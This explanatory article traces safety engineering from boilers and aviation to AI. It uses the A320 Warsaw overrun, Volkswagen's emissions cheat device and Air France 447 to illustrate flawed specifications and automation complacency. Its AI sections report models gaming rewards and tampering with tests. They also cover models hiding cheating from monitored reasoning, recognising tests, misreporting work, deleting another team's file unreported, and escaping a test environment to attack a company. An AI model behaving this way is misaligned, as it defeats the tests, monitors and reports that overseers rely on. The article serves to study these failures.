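# Failure Modes Known Before AI, and What Aviation, Nuclear Power and Other Safety Fields Teach About Anticipating Them

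## How engineers came to study failure

Safety engineers work out how a machine, together with the people and organisations around it, could cause harm, and change its design or operation before harm occurs. The field began with the steam boilers, railways and factory machinery of the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, aviation, nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and the military each developed their own version. Several failures that now worry developers of artificial intelligence (AI) first appeared in these fields, including machines that satisfied a badly written requirement and backups that failed together.

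In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks (2024) treats AI safety as part of safety engineering and draws general lessons from aeroplanes and nuclear plants. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, found little sign that AI researchers or policymakers had absorbed those lessons. How far the lessons apply to AI depends on what each field learned and what kind of machine it learned from.

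### Four terms and a pressure cooker

A pressure cooker is a small boiler with a lid that the cook takes off by hand. In May 2025, SharkNinja recalled about 1.8 million of them in the United States because users could open the lid during pressure cooking. The recall notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), *SharkNinja Recalls 1.8 Million Foodi Multi-Function Pressure Cookers Due to Burn Hazard* (2025), lists 106 reports of burns. The following February, CPSC (2026) told owners of about 43,500 Gourmia cookers to throw them away. Their lids could also open under pressure. The float valve, which rises when the cooker is under pressure and drops when it isn't, sits inside the handle, where it is hard to see. The volume marks on the inner pot are also wrong, so a cook who relies on them can overfill it.

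Each of these faults is a failure mode, which is a particular way in which a part, a system or an organisation can go wrong. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. Here the hazard is a pot under pressure with a lid that somebody can open, though nobody is burned until somebody opens it. A safeguard is any device, procedure or person meant to prevent a hazard from causing harm. The lid lock, the float valve, the manual's instruction to wait and the cook who waits are all safeguards. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a lid blowing off in an empty kitchen. CPSC had five reports of hot contents escaping from Gourmia cookers, four of which involved severe burns. If the fifth person was unhurt, that incident was a near miss.

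The float valve rises and falls as its designer intended, but the cook can still get burnt because she cannot see it.

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT and one of the main writers on the subject, uses a chemical plant in *Safety III* (2020) to explain why engineers organise their work around hazards. A release of toxic gas kills people only if the wind carries it to them. The plant's designer controls whether the gas gets out, but not the wind or the neighbours, and so designs the plant to prevent a release. The best design makes the hazardous state impossible. If that can't be done, the engineer tries to make the state rare, then to get the system out of it before it does damage, and as a last resort to limit the damage with alarms, lifeboats and escape routes.

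Old boilers had a safeguard called a fusible plug. Water normally carries heat away from the plug. If the water level drops too far, the plug melts and steam escapes through the hole before the boiler can explode. A relief valve also limits the pressure, but a defective boiler may burst at a pressure below the valve's setting, so building codes may also cap steam pressure in crowded districts.

### Parts, then pilots

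Early safety work dealt mostly with parts. James Watt warned about high-pressure steam engines in the early 1800s, and boiler explosions later prompted the first successful federal safety regulation in the United States. In 1868 the US Patent Office granted its first patent for a machine safety device, an interlocking guard for a machine that bottled carbonated water. Early aviation relied on what engineers called "fly-fix-fly", which meant flying an aircraft, investigating the crash, repairing the fault and flying again. This stops the same accident from happening twice, but only after a first crash has revealed the fault.

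The study of failing parts became a discipline, reliability engineering, because of electronics. During the Second World War, according to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, 60 to 75 per cent of the vacuum tubes in radio communications equipment were failing, and the electronics on bombers ran for no more than 20 hours without trouble. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* credits statistics and mass production with making the field possible, and the unreliable vacuum tube with hastening it. A 1957 report by AGREE, a Pentagon advisory group, laid the field's foundation. Engineers in the field define reliability as the probability that a part will do what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions.

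The military cared because equipment made of reliable parts can still be unreliable. If a radio needs all of its 100 parts, each part works with probability 0.99, and the parts fail independently, the radio works with probability 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If a part is duplicated and only one of the two has to work, the chance of failure drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, again assuming independent failures.

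None of this explained accidents in which every part worked and the pilot did the wrong thing. The usual verdict was "pilot error", and factories similarly blamed workers. H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed in 1931 that people cause far more workplace accidents than unsafe conditions do, and opponents of safer machinery seized on the claim. Leveson objects that companies conducted most of the investigations behind such figures, and that blaming a careless worker cost them less than any other finding.

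Wartime psychologists studied the design of the cockpit. Alphonse Chapanis joined the US Army's aviation medicine laboratory in Ohio in 1942, when B-17 bombers were crashing on landing at an alarming rate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Alphonse Chapanis*, he noticed that the switches for the landing flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat side by side, so a pilot under stress could easily confuse them. Controls that pilots can tell apart by touch are now normal in aeroplanes, as The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022) reports.

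Two of his successors, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, collected pilots' errors systematically in 1947. One study covered 460 mistakes in operating controls. Its companion, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covered 270 mistakes in reading instruments. Fitts and Jones asked pilots to describe in detail, anonymously, an error they had made or watched. The most common specific error in reading instruments, misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, made up 13 per cent of the 270. In another 17 per cent, the pilot read an instrument backwards, so the correction made things worse. These percentages are a poor guide to how often each error occurred in flight, because they cover only errors that pilots remembered and chose to report. The more lasting finding was that pilots of every level of experience made these errors, and that better instruments should eliminate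 most of them. This work grew into the discipline of human factors, or ergonomics. Chapanis and two colleagues published its first textbook in 1949.

### Missiles with no pilot to blame

The US Air Force still blamed crews for most of the accidents in which it lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966. But in the 1950s it had also begun to develop intercontinental missiles, and these exploded even though they had no crew. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles entering service, four exploded in their silos during tests. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) traces the trouble to the division of labour. Each engineer was responsible for the reliability of his own component, but nobody was responsible for safety itself, and problems in how components worked together went unnoticed until too late. Repairs would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the whole fleet after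 less than two years.

The next missile, Minuteman, was the first weapon whose contract required a formal safety programme covering the whole system. The Department of Defense extended the requirement to all its development contracts in 1966. Its first military standard for system safety, as the discipline came to be called, dates from July 1969, according to the cover of the standard that replaced it, the department's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977).

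Its central idea is that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings, not of any single part. Leveson argues that examining a valve can show whether it is reliable, but not whether it is safe. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) gives the example of a gun, which is reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert, away from the shooter, but just as reliable and no longer safe when fired in a crowded shopping centre. Reliability and safety can even conflict, since a tank built to withstand higher pressure will burst less often but may do more damage when it does.

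Nuclear engineers faced the same question in the same years but answered it differently, because a reactor, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually be made safe by shutting it down. They relied on shutdown systems and on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards in series so that no single failure causes an accident. In their calculations they multiplied small probabilities together, as in the radio example, and so assumed that the safeguards would fail independently.

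### The organisation behind the machine

Sociologists were the last to broaden the study of failure. Barry Turner read the public inquiry reports on three British disasters and published *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. He found that trouble had built up for years beforehand, in what he called an incubation period, while people overlooked or misread the signs. He argued that one person's mistake rarely causes a catastrophe without the resources of a large organisation and a good deal of time. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) put more emphasis on the structure of the technology. The retrospective *Barry Turner* quotes a researcher who saw no sign that Perrow had known of Turner's work, so the two may well have developed many of these ideas independently.

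Engineers and regulators took up the management of safety later. *Safety management practices have changed significantly over time*, from Australia's radiation safety agency (ARPANSA), dates the change to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor accident, both in 1986. Managers had been held responsible for safety long before that. Hale and Hovden cite the code of the Babylonian king Hammurabi, which condemned a mason to death if a house he built fell down and killed its owner. But regulators had mostly told managers what to provide for safety, not how to manage it.

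Histories of the field often divide this work into periods, and the dates roughly fit. Dekker (2019), in *The Science of Safety*, puts human factors in the 1940s, system safety in the 1950s and 60s, and man-made disasters and normal accidents in the 1970s and 80s. But the newer disciplines did not replace the older ones, and their members disagree about the past. Leveson wrote her history to rebut the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who describes traditional safety work as mainly a reaction to accidents. She argues that prevention has come first for a century, and cites American standards of 1914 under which engineers were to define hazards and then design them out. Her evidence supports this for what the best engineers recommended, but her own account of the Air Force before the missiles suggests that practice could lag far behind.

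### How an AI model is made

All these disciplines developed around machines whose builders had decided what each part was for. AI models are different because of how developers make them.

A model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Training sets them, without anyone typing in the rules of grammar or the facts of chemistry. In the first stage, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and at each point compares its prediction with the word that follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, which is about 0.7 if the probability was a half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then shifts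 all the parameters very slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this an immense number of times.

The result continues text fluently but is not yet a good assistant. So developers train it further on examples of good answers, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing code that passes tests. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens whatever earns a higher score, which is called the reward.

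An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. Ordinary software around the model carries out its output as a command and feeds the result back in as new text, repeating this until the task ends. An agent's mistake can therefore do damage, such as deleting a file, before anyone sees it, whereas a person usually reads a chatbot's output before it has any effect.

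Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, rather than whatever its training happened to reward. It is also the name of the research field that works on this. A model is misaligned if it can do a sum but gives a wrong answer because wrong answers of that sort scored well in training, whereas a model that can't do the sum is merely incapable.

An engineer can estimate the pressure at which a boiler will burst from its drawings and the properties of its steel. Developers cannot make a comparable calculation from the design of an AI model. The design fixes the form of the function and the training procedure, but the same form can yield a helpful assistant or a malicious one, depending on the parameters. Developers can inspect every parameter, but none has a stated purpose, and huge numbers of them act together to produce each answer. Researchers have explained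 only some of what groups of parameters do. Developers therefore rely heavily on tests, which cover only the situations somebody thought to try.

Training does not supply the missing guarantee either, because, as Dobbe points out, optimising a score can make bad outputs less likely but cannot rule them out. In 2022 he saw no workable way to build firm safety constraints into large learned models. He also warns against looking only inside the model. Suppose police use a model to predict crime and already patrol some districts more heavily than others. They make more arrests there, the arrests become data for the next version, and the bias grows even if engineers have corrected the first model's outputs by some measure of fairness. As with the valve, the hazard comes from how the parts of the system interact, so inspecting one part alone will miss it.

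### Known failures and working remedies

Comparisons between AI and older technology tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that engineers knew about a failure mode before AI, that they knew a remedy for it, and that the remedy works for AI.

Fitts and Jones described a failure mode well but mostly had no remedy for it. They expected new instruments to remove most reading errors, but said the redesign would first require a lot of research into what people need from a display.

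Many American railway workers died because they had to step between carriages to couple them. Managers blamed the deaths on carelessness. An 1896 *Scientific American* article, quoted by Leveson, said that inventors had shown twenty years earlier that carriages could couple automatically. The railways did not adopt the equipment until Congress required it in 1893, and by 1896 the death rate had fallen by 35 per cent. A failure may therefore persist after a remedy has been invented, because no law requires the remedy or no one will pay for it.

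Duplicating parts made equipment built from unreliable tubes more dependable, because one tube can burn out while its neighbour keeps working. Duplication does not protect against design errors, and Leveson says it is not useful for software, where the second copy contains the same mistake as the first. Two copies of an AI model have the same problem, because their parameters are identical. A second model with different training might make a better backup, but only tests on such models can show how much better.

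## Machines that follow a flawed instruction or measure

A machine can meet its specification exactly and still cause an accident if the specification leaves out a situation that later arises. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 70 people aboard, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. Polish investigators found that the aircraft had been in working order, but the pilots could not brake for nine seconds after its first wheels touched down.

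### Nine seconds in Warsaw

Besides wheel brakes, an airliner has two devices that slow it on the runway. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and cut their lift, so the aircraft's weight presses on the wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Deploying either device in the air can be disastrous. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok, and all 223 people aboard died.

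The A320 therefore had a lock on both devices that the pilots could not override. The reversers would open only when each of the two main landing gears carried at least 6,300 kilograms, enough to compress its shock absorber. The spoilers would extend only under the same load or when wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The wheel brakes had no such lock, but they worked only once the wheels were turning fast enough.

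The crew had been warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they approached 20 knots faster than usual. But the wind had shifted behind them, and at touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and the aircraft's ground speed was 170 knots. The pilot dipped the right wing to counter the crosswind, and the right wheels touched 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and the left landing gear did not take its share until nine seconds and 755 metres later.

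The pilots believed both sides of the landing gear were on the runway. The pilot flying pressed the brakes, found they did nothing and asked the other to help. When the left shock absorber finally compressed, the spoilers rose and the thrust reversers began to open. The wheel brakes started working about four seconds later, but the runway was so wet that the tyres slid over the water. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an earth bank 90 metres beyond it. A passenger and one of the pilots died.

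The computers had followed their rules. No single sensor can detect whether a plane is on the ground, so the designers used weight on both landing gears as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. The proxy works in an ordinary landing, but it failed in a fast, tilted landing with a tailwind on a wet runway, when the pilots most needed to stop.

The delay caused by the lock probably kept the aircraft from stopping in time. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complained that people argued about the software in such accidents without the numbers needed to judge its importance. The flight recorder allows a rough estimate. On the runway, the aircraft slowed by about 2.1 metres per second every second. At that rate, an aircraft moving at 170 knots, or 87 metres per second, needs 87² / (2 × 2.1), or about 1,800 metres, to stop. This one had 2,030 metres left when the right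 wheels touched. That margin is only about 230 metres, however, and braking might have been weaker at first with so little weight on the wheels.

The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, since the pilots could have seen the tailwind on their displays and gone around for another attempt. They listed the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor. A looser lock would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also have made it easier for a reverser to open in flight. The same landing-gear test can cause other problems. Airbus describes a later incident in which a pilot applied full thrust while the reversers were still opening. Each engine's computer used the compression of the landing gear to determine whether the aircraft was on the ground, and therefore whether to close its reverser. The aircraft arrived at the gate with three of the four reverser doors on one engine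 still open.

### Errors in the requirements

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, probably failed through the opposite error. Its engines were supposed to stop when sensors in the legs detected the surface. When the legs unfolded high above the ground, the jolt could produce a false signal, which the software stored. NASA's review board thought the engines had most likely shut down about 40 metres up. Engineers knew about the jolt but left it out of the requirements they gave the programmers.

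Leveson finds that in nearly all the software-related accidents she has studied, the code did what its programmers intended, but the requirements left out a case or rested on a wrong assumption about the equipment around the computer. She includes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 among these accidents. Her claim comes from reading accident reports, and it is partly true by definition, because after any accident someone can write a requirement that would have prevented it.

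Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993) classifies 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could affect safety came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software should interact with the rest of the system.

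Testing a program against its specification cannot reveal that the specification is wrong, and the A320's lock would have passed any such test.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

People also follow flawed specifications, often knowing that they are flawed. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases in which an organisation rewarded one behaviour while hoping for another. One insurance company wanted its staff to pay claims accurately, and measured this by counting complaints and returned cheques. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones tended to keep quiet, so the staff learned to pay when in doubt. Kerr also noted that American soldiers in the Second World War went home when their side had won, whereas those in Vietnam went home when their tour of duty ended, which gave them a reason to avoid danger until then.

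Kerr thought managers were too fond of simple, countable standards and focused too much on behaviour that is easy to see. He did not think the workers were irrational, since they had understood the real rules better than the people who wrote them.

In the same year Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a related point about monetary policy. The Bank had hoped to steer the economy using a stable statistical relationship between the amount of money and interest rates, but the relationship broke down. Goodhart remarked that such regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this observation, known as Goodhart's law, its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

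The law covers several mechanisms, and one of them requires no dishonesty at all. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and random error, which are independent and both follow a bell curve. If a candidate scores *s* points above average, the expected quality above average is

*s* × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's apparent advantage is luck. Selecting more strongly for high scores widens the gap in points between score and quality. The problem is worse when candidates can raise the error directly, as the insurance staff did by overpaying. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, separates the two cases because they need different remedies. More accurate measurement reduces the luck but does little about people who have found a way to raise the score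 without doing the work.

### Volkswagen's two engines in one

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. American regulators allowed the cars in question to emit up to 0.07 grams per mile. As a proxy for driving, they tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed, published sequence of speeds so that results would be comparable.

When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017, it admitted that its managers had realised around 2006 that they could not build a diesel that would both meet the new American emissions limit and sell well. Strong pollution controls increase fuel use, wear out parts, or use up a fluid that the owner has to refill. So the engineers used software that applied the controls fully only during a test.

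The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect emissions tests. A car being tested on rollers can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the wheel. Moritz Contag and colleagues analysed the code in *How They Did It* (2017) and found stored curves of distance against time for the official tests, with a margin on either side. The engine ran in its clean mode while the car's distance over time stayed within the margins of one curve, and the software switched it to the dirty mode once the car went outside them.

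The detector sometimes misclassified ordinary driving as a test. Cars began to have hardware failures, and engineers suspected that the clean mode was running too often on the road. In response, Volkswagen added the steering angle as a signal to improve the detector and installed the new version in cars it had already sold.

The researchers who discovered the fraud were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesels built for the stricter American market were clean on the road. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment. The university had developed such equipment after a 1998 settlement, in which makers of truck engines settled similar accusations that their engines polluted more on the motorway than in the test.

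Results published in 2014 showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, reaching about 2.5 grams per mile. A Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars passed when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation for the Volkswagen results.

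Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. They and the EPA then withheld approval for the 2016 models, and in September 2015 the company admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. The EPA put emissions at 10 to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. That year, Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths. Since 2017, the European Union has also required new car models to pass a test on the road.

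### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about flawed instructions long before computers controlled brakes or engines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he considered machines that act too quickly for people to intervene. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He compared such machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants wishes literally. He also discussed a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that learned to play draughts better than Samuel could.

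Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it appears to have, he said, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer chose.

Samuel's argument holds for the A320, whose lock contained only what engineers had put there, but it does not answer Wiener's fear that people would put in the wrong thing. The argument is weaker still for machines that learn, because a programmer who writes a scoring rule may have no idea which behaviour will score well. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program steered the boat in circles round a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about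 20 per cent more than human players.

### AI models that cheat

The boat is an example of specification gaming, in which an AI system scores well on its stated objective while defeating the purpose behind it. Researchers often call this reward hacking, especially when a model learns it in training. Language models can do it in more ways than a game-playing program because they can write code and change files. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the game's files or software in 88 per cent of its runs and never won a normal game.

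The newest models from some developers cheat much less. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with repeated runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching the goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

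| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the statistical uncertainty for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, ranges from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The difference between 1 and 60 per cent is far too large to be chance, so cheating is not a fixed property of language models. But the rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios and may differ on harder or more tempting tasks. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.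 InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that they were looking for the test answers.

One remedy is to add the missing condition to the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any warning, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time, but only 26.1 per cent of the time without cheating. A warning that listed banned behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. However, a warning increased cheating in four models, and some of the rest moved from searching the web for solutions to probing the computers that ran the test. A longer list of prohibitions therefore helps, but, like the requirements for the Mars lander, it depends on its author thinking of every case.

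Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Ninety-four per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed also cheated, and 34 per cent cheated even when an AI reviewer had visibly rejected the cheat.

Punishing signs of cheating can make the cheating harder to detect. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for evidence of shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning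 over the course of training, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen sharply. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very likely caused the decline in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. It is still a clear case of Goodhart's law, because mentions of cheating were a useful measure of it until training made them a target.

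### Recognising a test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone designing them to. Their training text includes discussions of AI testing, and artificial tasks often have telltale features, such as an invented company or an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave.

Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given a random example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human comparison group. Newer models may well do better.

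There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' reasoning often included statements that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

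The resemblance to Volkswagen is close in effect but much weaker in intent. Prosecutors could show what the company's engineers knew and wanted, but with a model there may be no comparable plan to find. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models in a British government test denied cheating when asked. Yet *why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misrepresent their work without any sign in their reasoning of a plan to deceive. Before a false report, a model typically writes only that it will summarize the work.

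The repair also differs. Contag and colleagues identified the curves in Volkswagen's code, and a programmer could delete them. A model has no separate routine for recognising tests, and the knowledge it uses to recognise them also helps it understand ordinary requests. Gray Swan prevents models from memorising its test questions by keeping them private and so out of training data, but a model may still notice that a situation looks artificial.

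The engineers in West Virginia exposed Volkswagen's software by measuring the cars on the road, without needing to understand the code. AI developers can likewise examine samples of real use, but rare failures are harder to find this way. A model may do serious harm only once in a very large number of tasks, whereas a dirty diesel pollutes on every mile. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a harm happens less than once in a million tasks, a developer would have to check about three million randomly chosen tasks and find no cases.

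## People left to supervise automation

The pilots at Warsaw could not override the A320's lock. More often, designers let a person overrule the machine and count on that person as the last safeguard. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes this job harder and makes people worse at it. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from cockpits.

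### What automation leaves to people

Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much of the work as they can. The operators keep the tasks that were too difficult to specify for a machine, and they must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that supervisors get no chance to practise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. A takeover also tends to come when something has already gone wrong, so it requires more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her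 day relied on skills their supervisors had learned as manual operators, and that the next generation would not have them.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act at once has no time for this.

Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The automation may also compensate for a growing fault, which hides the fault from operators until the automation can no longer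 compensate.

Bainbridge's last argument is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," and it does not depend on human weakness. A company installs a computer because the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account. People then can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the computer and the supervisor disagree, it isn't clear which to trust.

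The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is cheap and simple. She argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For slower failures, she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Her five-page paper argues from other people's studies and contains almost no numbers.

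### Complacency in the laboratory

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that people miss more failures when they come to rely on automation. Forty volunteers worked on a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some volunteers the system caught a consistently high or consistently low share of malfunctions, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

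After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the first group had automation that was consistently poor, so consistency may matter as much as reliability.

In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to monitor the automation, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable it was. This qualifies Bainbridge's claim about attention, since the volunteers could keep watch for half an hour when they had no other task. It doesn't refute her claim, because failures in a laboratory have to occur often enough to measure detection, whereas a plant operator may wait months for one.

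Psychologists call the effect automation complacency. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who later tested 120 people without pilot training, define it as the inability to detect a malfunction in the automation. That definition doesn't imply a fault of character, although the name sounds like one. Someone with three tasks may be sensible to check the automated one less often because it usually works, and will still miss some failures. If so, telling people to be more vigilant will not help much unless they also have less to do.

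### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The flight recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years. After they were recovered, the French accident investigation agency, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the last minutes of the flight second by second.

The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in charge at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals then probably blocked the airspeed probes. The computers received conflicting speeds, so they disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust and switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

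| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot flying takes the controls and begins to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and the pilot keeps raising the nose |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
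| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft would have stayed almost level if the pilot had left its pitch alone, and it needed only moderate corrections to keep the wings level. Instead it climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed, and stalled. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning or applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

The cockpit gave them poor information. The screens listed the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot, but did not show that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked the stall warning. A flood of alarms had similarly confused the operators at Three Mile Island in 1979. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and reappeared, and may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning stopped when the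 measured speed fell too low for the computers to accept the angle readings. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

The accident fits most of Bainbridge's argument, but lost skill was only part of the co-pilots' problem. They had never trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. Their simulator exercises on stalls were set at about 10,000 feet, and they knew a stall was coming. Routine flights gave them little practice either. In the previous six months, the more experienced co-pilot had logged 204 flying hours but only nine landings.

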